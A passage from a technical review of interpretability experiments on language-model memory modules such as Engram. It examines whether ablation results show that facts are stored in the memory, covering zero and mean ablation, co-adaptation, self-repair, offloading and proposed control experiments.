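Still, closed-book recall was the first ability to decline in every version of the experiment. Replacing a large OPT model with a smaller one had a similar effect. Going from 30 to 13 billion weights lowered performance on closed-book questions by more than 5%, while a model with 6.7 billion weights was good enough when the prompt contained the evidence. Jin and colleagues suggest that storing more independent facts takes more weights, whereas one small mechanism for using the prompt can serve many tasks.

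This weakens the inference from the Engram scores. SparseGPT removes weights throughout the network without looking for facts, and recall still suffers before reading does. One would therefore expect many kinds of damage to impair recall first, whether or not the missing part was a store of facts. The size of the Engram gap is more informative than its direction, but the pruning thresholds mark a fall of only 5%. Comparing the two would require knowing how well a pruned model reads by the time its TriviaQA score has dropped to 29% of normal.

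### Removing what few texts use

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a more selective experiment. The researchers started from the idea that a model reproduces memorised text using patterns of weights that matter for few other texts. To find these patterns, they measured curvature, which is how sharply a model's prediction error rises when its weights change slightly in a given direction.

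For any single memorised passage, some directions are very steep, because a small change along them ruins the recitation. These directions differ from passage to passage, so they look almost flat when averaged over a large body of text, while directions that many texts share stay steep. Directions that are flat in the average are therefore good candidates for narrow, specialised uses.

The researchers worked on OLMo-2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They ran about 20 million tokens of text through it and recorded two things for each feed-forward weight matrix W: the vectors going in, and the gradients coming back, which describe how changes in the output would affect the error. From these they obtained a set of input directions v and output directions u, and rewrote the matrix as a sum:

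W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢ vⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀ W vⱼ

Each term is a component of the matrix, and an approximation called K-FAC gives its average curvature as λᵢμⱼ, the product of one number for the output direction and one for the input direction. In two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25, Merullo and colleagues kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. The edit reduced the share of a set of memorised training passages that the model could recite from 99.9% to 3.4%.

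They then tested it on TriviaQA both with and without the relevant Wikipedia page.

| Test | Before the edit | After the edit | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, question only | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83% |
| TriviaQA with the Wikipedia page | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95% |
| PopQA | 80.7 | 59.8 | 74% |
| OpenBookQA, question only | 80.4 | 80.0 | 100% |
| OpenBookQA with the relevant fact | 88.8 | 89.4 | 101% |
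| GSM8K | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66% |

The two TriviaQA rows provide the comparison that the Engram experiment lacks. The edit lowered the score by 13.2 points when the model had only the question and by 4.0 when it also had the page. Before the edit, the model scored slightly lower with the page than without it. Afterwards, it scored 7.2 points higher with the page. The edited model evidently depended more on the page and could still use it.

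OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test of school science, is an exception. Its scores held up even when the model had only the question. Common knowledge may be more robust than trivia, and the edit's effect on different kinds of facts is consistent with this. Accuracy hardly changed for relations that are frequent in training text, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% for companies and their chief executives. Han and colleagues similarly found that switching off DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's memory hurt answers about obscure subjects most.

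Even a matched pair like this can't show whether the model has lost a fact or fails to recognise the name in the question. With the page in the prompt, the model can find "El Alamein" by matching the spelling and copy the country from the same sentence, without recognising what the name refers to.

### Why mathematics fell too

MATH and MGSM both require written answers, so guessing can't explain why the model kept only 36% of its score on MATH and 44% on MGSM. Cheng and colleagues set such tasks aside as potentially noisy, but noise should push some scores up and others down, and both of these fell by more than half.

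Some of the loss may come from the length of the answers. A trivia answer is a few tokens long, while a solution to a mathematics problem has many steps, and one mistake usually makes the final answer wrong. Suppose that silencing the memory made each step 9% less reliable. On a five-step problem the model would keep 0.91⁵, or 62%, of its score, the same as the figure for GSM8K. On a ten-step problem it would keep 39%, close to the figure for MATH. The step counts are invented, but they show that a small drop in the reliability of each step can cause a large drop in the score.

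The programming tests fit this explanation. The model kept 76% of its score on CruxEval, where it predicts the input or output of a short program, but only 68% on MBPP and 58% on HumanEval, where it has to write a whole program. MGSM fits less well, because its translated problems should take the same number of steps as the originals in GSM8K, yet each step would have to become about 15% less reliable instead of 9%. TriviaQA doesn't fit at all. If an answer had three tokens and each was 91% as reliable as before, the model would keep 75% of its score, but it kept 29%. Length may therefore explain much of the damage to mathematics, while the damage to recall may be a separate effect.

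Mathematics itself may also depend on recall. Competition problems often require a theorem or a formula, and even a simple sum may draw on something close to a memorised fact. Merullo and colleagues give an example from GSM8K about sheep in three cities. After their edit, the model reasoned exactly as before and found the correct number for each city, but it wrote 20 + 80 + 160 = 220, where the original model had written 260.

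Other scores suggest that this was not an isolated drop. In BBH, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, the edit cut the model's score on multistep arithmetic from 29.2% to 11.6% and on object counting from 62.4% to 39.6%. But its score on evaluating logical expressions rose from 76.4% to 81.2%, and its average over all BBH tasks fell by less than 3 points. On the MMLU-Pro mathematics questions, its score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while computer science stayed at about 26%. These questions have up to ten options, so chance is at least 10%, and retention in mathematics, corrected for chance, is at most 44%.

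Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model memorised individual sums or calculates them with a fragile mechanism that few other tasks use. If Engram's memory holds such sums, the mathematics results fit better with the idea that it stores facts. A lookup over three tokens can cover all of "7 × 8", and a table that stores the names of battles might also store products. A breakdown of Engram's BBH score by task would help, because the published 67% is an average that could reflect a collapse in arithmetic with logic intact, or a moderate loss on every task.

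The remaining explanation is that the ablation damaged the network in general, and the damage shows up in long calculations. This is hard to rule out with benchmark scores alone, because they record only whether the final answer was right.

### Looking at probabilities instead of answers

Suppose a model with its memory on gives the correct answer, "Egypt", a probability of 60% and "Libya" 30%. If switching off the memory changes these to 35% and 36%, the model answers "Libya" and scores zero. It also scores zero if the probability of "Egypt" drops to one in ten thousand. Accuracy treats these outcomes as the same, although the model retains far more of the fact in the first.

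Per-token loss distinguishes the mild case from the severe one. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. In the example, it starts at 0.51 and rises to 1.05 in the mild case and 9.21 in the severe one. Loss needs no correction for the number of options. It also avoids the problem of long answers, because the researcher gives the model the correct text before each token, so an early mistake can't affect later ones.

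Measuring loss on the answer tokens, with and without a passage, would give a finer version of the matched comparison. Liusie and Raina use a related idea to measure how much a test question depends on its passage, a quantity they call contextual mutual information. Cheng and colleagues report loss for their intact models but only retained benchmark scores for the silenced model.

Average loss over ordinary text would be a much less useful score, as the pruning experiments illustrate. Jin and colleagues measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss, so lower is better. Pruning 30% of the weights raised perplexity only from 6.6 to 6.8 in LLaMA-13B and from 10.9 to 11.0 in the larger OPT model. By then, closed-book accuracy was already close to its limit of a 5% drop. Few tokens in ordinary text depend on a rare fact, so errors on them barely change the average. At 60% pruning,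 LLaMA-13B's perplexity had risen by about half, to 10.0, yet the models' average accuracy at learning an invented linear rule from the prompt was still within 5% of normal.

### Attention stayed on

The model kept most of its reading scores with its memory silenced, so it can't depend on the memory for most of what those tests measure. Cheng and colleagues also suggest that reading relies mainly on the backbone's attention, but the experiment can't show this. Every attention layer and every expert was running throughout, so the result can't separate their contributions.

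Both abilities need attention, because reading uses it to carry words from the passage and recall uses it to piece together names. Switching off all attention would therefore ruin both, and we would learn nothing about either. It is worth testing instead whether damaging attention hurts reading more than recall. If it does, that would be the missing half of a double dissociation.

Jin and colleagues tried something close to this in LLaMA-13B by pruning only the attention layers or only the feed-forward layers. As the usual view of feed-forward layers predicts, recall suffered more when they were pruned. Removing 60% of their weights lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by 14% more than removing 60% of the attention weights. But both kinds of pruning reduced the model's ability to learn an invented linear rule from the prompt about equally, so damage to attention did not selectively impair the use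 of the prompt.

These results come from only one model, and learning a rule from labelled numbers is not the same as reading a passage. The feed-forward layers in LLaMA-13B also have about twice as many weights as the attention layers, so removing 60% of each takes about twice as many weights from the feed-forward layers. That may explain part of the extra damage to recall.

Another method may show the reverse pattern, harming comprehension more than recall. Merullo and colleagues compared their own edit with BalancedSubnet, an existing method that learns which individual feed-forward weights to switch off so that the model fails on a sample of memorised text but still predicts other text well. BalancedSubnet raised perplexity by about as much as their edit did, but the TriviaQA score fell by only 1.4 points without the Wikipedia page (from 78.0 to 76.6) and by 5.2 points with it (from 76.0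 to 70.8).

The differences are small, though, and BalancedSubnet did far more harm than the curvature edit on Relations, another recall test, which uses short factual prompts. The differences may also have a simpler explanation. BalancedSubnet makes the model produce nonsense when a prompt resembles memorised text, and a Wikipedia page is the sort of text a model is likely to have memorised. A convincing test would have to damage the attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) that copy words from a passage, and then ask the same questions with and without the passage.

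## Did the model lose facts, or was the network broken?

Switching off Engram-27B's memory could lower its scores even if the memory held no facts, because the later layers learned to work with the memory's output. Cheng, Tian and colleagues warned about this mismatch. It can do harm through normalisation, for example, because layers usually rescale the running vector to a standard size before they use it. Suppose an earlier layer writes a signal of 3 in one direction of the vector, and the memory always adds 4 at right angles to it. The vector's length is 5, so rescaling it to length 1 turns the signal into 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. Without the memory, the length is only 3 and the same signal becomes 1, so later layers receive it two thirds stronger than in training.

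He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, measured how much of a loss this sort of disruption can cause. They built a small language model whose modules can communicate only through one shared channel. One module reads who holds each object and another reads where each person is, so a question like "Where is the football?" needs both. Four such models answered 98% of these questions correctly with the channel on and 21–27% with its messages set to zero. But the module that gives the answer still had its own records, and could have scored 46–53% by making the best possible use of them. Roughly a third of the drop in accuracy therefore came from the network failing to use the information it still had.

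### What goes in place of the missing output

The next layer needs numbers to work on, so an experimenter who removes a component's output has to put something in its place. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the usual choices:

- Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros.
- Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a set of texts.
- Resample ablation uses the output that the component produced for a different prompt.
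- Optimal ablation uses a constant, chosen to make the model's error as small as possible.

Suppressing Engram's output completely is zero ablation. There is no general reason to expect an output of zero to be neutral for the layers that follow.

In an invented example, a model is asked whether a battle took place in Egypt or Libya. Component B holds the fact and outputs +1 for Egypt and −1 for Libya. Component A has no information about battles and always outputs a number close to 10. A later layer has learned to add the two outputs and subtract 10, and the model answers "Egypt" if the result is positive and "Libya" if it is negative.

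| Battle | Correct answer | A | B | Normal result | A set to 0 | A set to its mean, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Alamein | Egypt | 10.2 | +1 | 1.2 | −9 | 1 |
| Sidi Barrani | Egypt | 9.8 | +1 | 0.8 | −9 | 1 |
| Tobruk | Libya | 10.2 | −1 | −0.8 | −11 | −1 |
| Gazala | Libya | 9.8 | −1 | −1.2 | −11 | −1 |

Setting A to zero makes the model answer "Libya" every time, which lowers its accuracy from 100% to 50%, the level of chance. If A is set to its mean instead, all four answers are still correct. An experimenter who tried only zero ablation might conclude that A stored the model's knowledge of North African battles.

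*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a component's output into an average, μ, and a part that varies with the prompt, δ(x). Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). Anything a component contributes about one particular battle must be in δ(x), because μ is the same for every prompt.

The choice between zero and mean ablation matters more when the average output is further from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports results from both methods on small sets of units that matter for grammar, in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama and Mistral, the average outputs were close to zero and the two methods caused almost the same pattern of losses, with correlations of 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, where many averages were not close to zero, the correlation was only 0.541.

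The ablation method can change the size of an effect without changing its pattern. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the 0.1% of neurons most important for language tasks in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Accuracy on those tasks fell by 8.5 points when the neurons' values were replaced with zeros, 6.2 when they were replaced with averages, and 19.6 when they were replaced with values from a contrasting prompt. Accuracy on other kinds of task fell by less than one point with all three methods, so the damage was largely specific to language tasks even though its size varied threefold. For factual recall in GPT-2 small, *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that the first feed-forward layer was the most important component whether outputs were zeroed, replaced with their mean or swapped, although the measured effects differed in size.

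*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports a case in which the result depends on the ablation method. The experimenters first replaced the components that seemed responsible for a prediction and left the rest of the model unchanged. Zero, mean and resample ablation gave results within seven points of each other. The experimenters then kept those components and replaced everything else. The prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros but in only 3% with resampled outputs. Many of the other components normally lower the predicted token's score, so setting them to zero can leave the token with a higher score than in the intact model.

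Silencing Engram is closer to the first test, because the modules sit at only two of 30 layers. But the choice can matter there too, as Han and colleagues showed by testing DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with average rows.

### When other parts take over

Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads normally help produce that name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the margin by which the model scores "Mary" above "John", which is normally 2.57. Switching off all three heads changed it by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensated. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

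McGrath and colleagues called this self-repair the Hydra effect in 2023, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. A backup head is hard to find in the intact model because removing it alone does little or nothing. Gong and colleagues therefore measured the effect of removing each candidate head twice, once with the three main heads on and once with them off, and ranked the heads by how much their effect grew. A true backup had a 94% chance of outranking another head, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

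They also checked that the backups weren't reacting to damage of any kind. When they removed other sets of three heads whose loss did about as much harm, the same ranking was no better than chance at identifying the backups. When they removed the main heads but held the backups at their normal outputs, the preference for "Mary" fell sharply.

Something similar may happen in Engram-27B. The memory could contribute to reading comprehension even though the model kept 81–93% of its reading scores without it, if the backbone can do the same work when the memory is off. He and Wu deliberately created such a case by giving two of their models a second route between the modules and switching the main channel off for half of the training examples. When the channel was zeroed after training, the models lost only 22 and 6 of 512 answers. But replacing a message with one from a different input changed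 76 and 134 answers to what the new message implied, compared with 3 and 2 when the replacement was random noise. The models used the channel whenever it was on, but zeroing it gave little sign of this.

### Engram in an image generator

A collapse after ablation may be weak evidence of what a memory contains, as an experiment with Engram shows. In *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built the module into a transformer that generates pictures, handling each image much like a text. A tokenizer turns each picture into a 16 by 16 grid of tokens from a vocabulary of 4,096, and the transformer learns to predict them one after another for a given class, such as goldfish or volcano. Engram looked up the last two or three tokens, as it does with words. A table of short patterns ought to be useful because patches of sky, fur and brick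 recur in many pictures, and the researchers confirmed beforehand that short runs of tokens do too.

The researchers judged the results by FID, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, and lower scores are better. A plain transformer scored 2.02. None of the seven versions with Engram matched it, however the researchers divided the same total number of weights between backbone and memory. The version they examined most closely scored 2.43.

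They then replaced that trained model's gate, which normally varies from token to token, with a constant. They computed these FID scores from 10,000 images instead of 50,000, which raises them, so they are comparable only with one another.

| Gate | FID |
|---|---|
| 0 (memory off) | 115.09 |
| 0.10 | 4.49 |
| 0.25 | 4.52 |
| Learned gate | 4.89 |
| 0.50 | 4.92 |
| 0.75 | 6.30 |
| 1 | 6.53 |

A small, constant amount of memory at every token gave slightly better images than the learned gate, so the model didn't need to vary its use of the table from token to token. This counts against reading the jump from 4.89 to 115 as the original Engram paper's reasoning would, as a sign that the table was the main store of what the model had learned about pictures.

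Next, the researchers kept the image the same and changed only the tokens that the hash function received. They recorded the new rank of the model's original top prediction, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predictions as a whole had shifted. If the predictions had not changed, the rank would be 1 and the divergence 0.

| What the lookup received | Average rank of the original first choice | Divergence |
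|---|---|---|
| Tokens from an image of the same class | 4.46 | 0.215 |
| Tokens from an image of a different class | 4.62 | 0.216 |
| Random tokens | 6.07 | 0.321 |
| The same row for every pattern | 292.94 | 2.27 |
| Random numbers in place of the trained table | 1,313.50 | 4.03 |

Tokens from a goldfish and tokens from a volcano had nearly the same effect on a picture of a goldfish, so the table seems to hold little class-specific information. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model does not use the address to select content. This slightly overstates the result, because even tokens from the same class pushed the original first choice down to fourth or fifth place on average and changed about a third of the top five predictions. The rows may well contain information about local textures that many classes share.

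In the last experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a new model from scratch with a table of random numbers that training could not alter. Its FID was 2.53, only 0.10 worse than with a learned table, and it did better on the Inception Score, another measure of image quality (285 against 259, where higher is better). Random numbers therefore did little harm when the model was trained with them from the start, although they had ruined the predictions of a finished model. The explanation is co-adaptation, meaning that the finished model's backbone had come to rely on the particular vectors it received during training, though it could have learned to rely on almost any others.

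The random table was never trained, so it held nothing learned about pictures. Wang and colleagues closed the gate only in the model with a learned table, but closing it in the model with the random table might well have made performance collapse just as badly. An experimenter who saw only that collapse would wrongly conclude that the random table stored the model's knowledge.

A random table still carries some information. It gives each short run of tokens its own fixed vector, which works as a label, and the trainable weights that read the vector can learn how to use each label. The experiment removed what the table had learned but still gave each pattern its own label.

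### Why text may be different

The image model had little benefit from its memory to lose, because even with a learned table it was worse than a plain transformer of the same size. In Cheng, Tian and colleagues' text models, however, a memory of the right size improved predictions.

FID may also be too coarse to detect the loss of individual facts. It compares thousands of images at once, so a generator that confused two rare birds could get almost the same score as before, whereas a trivia test counts every wrong name as an error. Facts are also more arbitrary than textures. A model can use general patterns to continue a brick wall, but not to work out who wrote a particular novel. Wang and colleagues, whose generator had about 177 million weights, suggest that memory may matter more in larger models or where rare cases are important.

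One of their arguments does not transfer at all. They reason that a true retrieval system should work better with more of what it retrieves, whereas the image model worked best with a gate of around 0.1. But retrieved content can be valuable even when the gate is small. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded gates of about the same size in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which loses most of its answers to PopQA's questions when its table is empty. For "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", the gate they plotted was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers".

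Text doesn't guarantee that a memory will be useful, either. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 language models, describes two models whose gates nearly closed during training. By the end, no gate averaged more than 0.0141, and removing the memory made one of the models very slightly better. The developers released both models without the memory. They cite interference between phrases that share a row as a source of noise in the table.

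### Giving a model the wrong memory

If content matters, changing it while leaving the pathway intact should change the answers. Chen and colleagues came close to this test while trying to compress DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's table. They stored each number in about one bit instead of eight, which blurs every row but roughly preserves its direction and size. They then used the blurred rows for the gates only, for the values only, or for both.

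| What used the blurred rows | Change in PopQA accuracy (normally 52.4%) |
|---|---|
| Gates only | +0.08 points |
| Values only | −4.03 points |
| Both | −3.87 points |

The loss came entirely from the values, which carry the content, and mostly affected obscure subjects. Accuracy dropped by 6.2 points for the least popular quarter of the subjects and by 1.5 points for the most popular. Accuracy on TriviaQA did not fall. With the blurred table, the model attributed Anthony Burgess's *The Pianoplayers* to Ellen Gilchrist, another real author.

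General damage does not easily explain this, because a broken network should also struggle with easier questions. Emptying the table is a far more drastic change, but Chen and colleagues note that the answers remained well formed even then.

A different design from Apple lets researchers swap whole blocks of memory. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026) sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 broad topics, split each topic into 16 narrower ones, and repeated the split twice more. Each topic in the levels they use has its own block of feed-forward weights. For every question, a retriever finds the best-matching topic at each of these levels and adds the topics' blocks to a small model called the anchor.

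They asked a 1.4-billion-weight model for the atomic number of fermium. With the right blocks, it answered 100 and then named Albert Ghiorso as the element's discoverer. When they substituted the wrong block at the narrowest level in use, the model still answered 100 but got later details wrong. It still answered 100 when the blocks at the two narrower levels were wrong. It answered 92, the atomic number of uranium, only when the broadest block was wrong as well. In a second example, the model identified *Panthera pardus* as the leopard until two of the three blocks were wrong, and then called it the lion.

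In both cases the model kept writing fluent English. The substitute blocks had the same shape as the right ones and came from the same training, so they may have disturbed the network less than zeros would have. The fermium example suggests the answer was available in more than one place, because the model didn't need the narrower blocks to produce it.

Two examples are weak evidence, but the larger tests gave consistent results. The researchers trained a 160-million-weight anchor without memory and froze it, so it could not adapt to the blocks. They then replaced the best-matching block with others from the same neighbourhood of topics.

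| Test | No memory | Best-matching block | Neighbouring blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 55.5% | 60.9% | 55.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 27.1% | 29.9% | 28.2% |

The wrong blocks cancelled 5.1 of the 5.4 points that the memory had added on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and 1.7 of the 2.8 points it had added on ARC-Challenge, a harder set.

Pouransari and colleagues also trained a single generic block to go with every question. On seven tests that need specific knowledge, the frozen anchor averaged 34.1% alone, 34.7% with the generic block and 39.2% with blocks chosen for each question. The extra pathway alone added 0.6 points and choosing the right content added another 4.5, which is almost the opposite of the result for images.

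Apple's retriever chooses memory blocks once for a whole question, whereas Engram fetches new rows at every token. Apple's training also grouped documents by topic, which encouraged facts about chemical elements to collect in particular blocks. Apple's experiments show that a language model can store facts in a removable memory, but they can't show that Engram-27B did.

Lim and Chieu (2026) provide evidence on Engram's own kind of table. In *Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module*, they moved a trained table from one model to another. Normally this works only if both models split text into the same tokens. Lim and Chieu changed the hash function to work on characters, so that the same string leads to the same row however a tokenizer divides it. They trained a 7-billion-weight model with a table, froze the table, and trained a new 0.7-billion-weight model around it. They also trained a copy of the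 small model with no table.

| Small model | Average score on nine tests |
|---|---|
| Trained without the table | 56.0% |
| Trained with the table, table on | 58.4% |
| Trained with the table, table off | 52.8% |

The second model evidently benefited from rows it had not helped train. But the table raised the score by only 2.4 points, while switching it off lowered it by 5.6. More than half of the loss after ablation was therefore a side effect of having trained with the table. An experimenter who had only the on and off scores would have overestimated the table's contribution by more than a factor of two.

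Lim and Chieu did not try a table of random numbers, so some of the 2.4 points may come from the pathway. They also trained a version that could look up only single tokens. Switching off its table made almost no difference, so they concluded that the benefit came from longer phrases. But at the same stage of training, with both tables on, the single-token version scored 54.4% and the version with longer phrases scored 54.6%. Their comparison of training losses supports the conclusion better. The nine tests also mostly measure common sense, school science and language skills, so the useful content may not have been facts about people and places.

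In *Memory Grafting*, Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2026) varied the content more directly. They filled frozen tables with vectors that larger models had computed for three million common phrases, and trained a 0.9-billion-weight model around each table. The average score was 45.8% with vectors from GLM-4.7-Flash, 46.4% with those from DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 47.0% with those from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The pathway had the same design in all three, so the difference probably came from the quality of the vectors, though a range of 1.2 points is small.

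### Four controls for a language model

The text experiments make it likely that Engram-27B's table contained something useful. We still don't know how much of the fall to 29% on TriviaQA came from losing that content, but four further tests could narrow it down.

The easiest test is to replace the module's output with its average over a large body of text. This removes everything specific to a phrase but keeps any constant that later layers rely on. Filling the table with average rows, as Han and colleagues did, is slightly different, because the gate then responds to the average row and may close. If the TriviaQA score stayed near 29% of normal while mathematics scores recovered, the missing constant would explain the damage to mathematics, and the missing phrase-specific content would better explain the damage to trivia.

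Shuffling the addresses would give each phrase the rows of some other phrase. The later layers would receive the usual kind of vectors, but with the wrong content. A model that had kept its facts in the table should answer fluently but incorrectly, as Apple's model did about fermium. The gate complicates this test too, because it compares the memory with the context and might block a row that doesn't fit. The shuffle would then become another zero ablation. Experimenters could avoid this by computing the gate from the right rows and the value from the wrong ones, much as Chen and colleagues separated the two.

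A more deliberate swap could also help distinguish a table that holds answers from one that only identifies names. He and Wu used such a swap on their football question. In the original input, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In a second input, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. They inserted the second input's message about the football into the first. A model that does not use the message should output "room", and one that passes on a finished answer should output "kitchen". A model that uses the message only to identify Bill as the one with the football, and then looks up his location in the original input, should output "hospital". Their main models output "hospital" in 97% of cases. Two other models differed only in their training data, but one passed on finished answers and the other looked them up. Both failed when the channel was off,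 so ablation could not distinguish them.

A version for Engram could use a made-up story that places El Alamein in Norway and Tobruk in Peru. The experimenter would ask where the story places El Alamein, but swap in the rows for Tobruk when the model reaches the name in the question. If the model answered "Norway", the swap would have had no effect. "Peru" would suggest that the rows identify the place and the model then takes the country from the story. "Libya" would suggest that the rows bring in a fact from training.

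The noise-table control would repeat Wang and colleagues' last experiment with text by training a language model from scratch around frozen random rows of about the same size as learned ones. It needs the most compute of the four, though a smaller model than Engram-27B would do. If that model matched the original on TriviaQA, learned rows could not be essential for recall. The backbone might have stored the facts, with the random rows serving as labels for names. If the model fell well short on TriviaQA but not on reading comprehension, the learned content would matter for recall in particular.

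The last control is to remove the memory and briefly retrain the backbone so that its layers can adjust to the new vectors. To avoid teaching the missing facts again, experimenters could divide the test questions into two halves and remove every text about the second half from the retraining data. If accuracy on the second half recovered, the backbone must have already held those facts in a form it could not use. If reading and mathematics recovered but those answers did not, the facts were probably lost with the table. The intact model should get the same retraining for comparison, since further training can cause some forgetting. Testing both models every few hundred steps would also help, because an almost immediate recovery is unlikely to come from relearning thousands of separate facts.

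## Would the facts be missing if the module had never been there?

Comparing Engram-27B with a copy whose memory is switched off measures how much the model depends on that memory. Measuring how much the memory added to what the model knows requires a comparison with models that never had a memory, and Cheng and colleagues trained two such models. Dense-4B has 4.1 billion weights and one ordinary feed-forward layer in each block. MoE-27B, the mixture-of-experts baseline, has the same total size as Engram-27B. All three models learned from the same text in the same order and use the same number of weights for each token.

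The table gives their scores and Engram-27B's score with the memory off, calculated from its retained performance. The last column divides that memory-off score by Dense-4B's score.

| Benchmark | Dense-4B | MoE-27B | Engram-27B, memory on | Engram-27B, memory off | Memory off ÷ Dense-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 33.0 | 48.8 | 50.7 | 14.7 | 45% |
| TriviaQA-ZH | 62.8 | 74.8 | 76.3 | 33.6 | 53% |
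| PopQA | 15.1 | 19.2 | 19.4 | 8.5 | 56% |
| DROP | 41.6 | 55.7 | 59.0 | 47.8 | 115% |
| RACE-High | 66.0 | 75.4 | 78.2 | 65.7 | 100% |
| GSM8K | 35.5 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 37.6 | 106% |
| MGSM | 27.0 | 46.8 | 49.4 | 21.7 | 80% |
| MATH | 15.2 | 28.3 | 30.7 | 11.1 | 73% |

On TriviaQA, Engram-27B scored 1.9 points higher than MoE-27B, which has no memory module, but lost 36.0 points when its memory was switched off. On PopQA, it scored 0.2 points higher and lost 10.9. MoE-27B evidently keeps most of this knowledge in its experts and other layers. The two models could be answering different questions correctly, and only a question-by-question comparison would rule that out, but they were trained on the same text and have probably learned much the same facts.

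MoE-27B is a demanding comparison because it uses as many weights for 17 extra experts per layer as Engram-27B uses for its table. A model with neither would have about 21 billion weights, but none of the four models that Cheng and colleagues trained at this scale fits that description. A straight line between Dense-4B and MoE-27B, with size on a logarithmic scale, would put such a model's TriviaQA score at about 47. This crude estimate suggests that the table added around 4 points of trivia knowledge, far fewer than 36. The fourth model, Engram-40B, also suggests that the gain is small. It has the same backbone as Engram-27B and more than three times as much memory, but it scored only 1.1 points more on TriviaQA and 1.8 more on PopQA.

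The comparison with Dense-4B gives more support to the original interpretation. With its memory off, Engram-27B still has five times as many weights as Dense-4B, and it does about as well or better on reading tests. But it answers less than half as many trivia questions. The three factual tests are the only ones of the twenty on which it scored below about 70% of Dense-4B's score, even after a correction for guessing. The losses in mathematics also look smaller in this comparison, since 36% of Engram-27B's normal score on MATH is still 73% of Dense-4B's score.

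Recall dropped more than anything else, but that alone doesn't show that the facts were in the table. Jin and colleagues found that pruning weights throughout a network also hurts recall first, so a large model pruned heavily enough might show a similar pattern of losses.

### How the facts end up in the table

Training changes whichever weights reduce the error, and it has no preference for keeping a fact in the backbone. Suppose a model's score for "Egypt" is the sum of two trainable numbers, a from the backbone and b from the table, and training should bring the sum to 1. If the error is ½(1 − a − b)², each step of gradient descent (the basic method of training) changes both numbers in proportion to what is still missing:

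a ← a + r(1 − a − b)

b ← b + 5r(1 − a − b)

Here r is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The factor of 5 comes from Cheng and colleagues training the table at five times the base learning rate. If both numbers start at zero, b is always five times a, and training ends with a = 1/6 and b = 5/6. Switching off the table then removes five sixths of the score. If the table had never existed, the same rule would have raised a to 1.

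Real training uses more complicated update rules, and rows that serve several phrases receive conflicting signals, but the basic effect should carry over. Once the table supplies enough to get an answer right, the error is small, so the backbone gets little training signal to learn the same thing. This is called offloading, and it differs from co-adaptation, in which the backbone may have learned a fact but can't use it when the table's output is missing. Either could produce a score of 14.7, and we can't tell from MoE-27B's score which one did.

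### A model whose facts are all known

Researchers using TriviaQA can't control which facts appeared in a model's training data, or how often. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (Niu, 2026) avoids this problem by using invented facts. The paper mainly studies what happens when a fact is edited, but it also includes the most thorough set of knockouts on a model with a memory.

The invented world has 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 facts, about 40,000 in all, and each fact links the entity to another through one of the relations. The models also have to answer two-step questions, such as where a person's employer is based, which require using the answer from one fact to look up a second. Niu held back some combinations from training to test whether a model could put together facts it had only seen separately.

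The main model passes every input four times through a small backbone of three layers. After each of the first three passes, a router picks two experts from a memory of 128, and the model adds their output to its running vector. Unlike Engram's lookup, the router's choice depends on the running vector, which already reflects the question.

Niu trained five copies of the model from different random starting points, silenced the memory's output, and asked for 4,000 of the facts.

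| Model | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| With memory, memory on | 99.8% |
| With memory, memory off | 33% |
| Same backbone, trained without a memory | 99.8% |

The model trained without a memory lacks the experts' roughly 63 million weights, but it still learned nearly every fact, so the backbone had room for them. In the model trained with a memory, the backbone recalled only a third of the facts when the memory was switched off, though this varied considerably between copies (standard deviation 12 points). Niu concludes that this backbone had offloaded its facts to the memory during training. Niu did not retrain the backbone after the knockout, so some of the missing two thirds could still be there in a form it can't use.

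The model with a memory also began to solve the held-back two-step questions sooner, after 45,000 to 65,000 training steps, whereas the same backbone without one took 230,000 to 245,000. Niu attributes most of this difference to the extra weights. When the models were the same size, the one without a memory started solving them slightly sooner, after 146,000 steps on average against 166,000.

### One damaged part after another

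Niu then damaged the parts of the main model separately, either by setting a part's weights to zero or, in the partial deletions, by removing randomly chosen weights from the experts.

| Weights set to zero | Single facts recalled | Held-back two-step questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 80.7% |
| 25% of the experts' weights | 99.7% | 52.4% |
| 50% of the experts' weights | 79.1% | 2.0% |
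| 75% of the experts' weights | 11.6% | 0.1% |
| All of the experts' weights | 2.0% | 0.1% |
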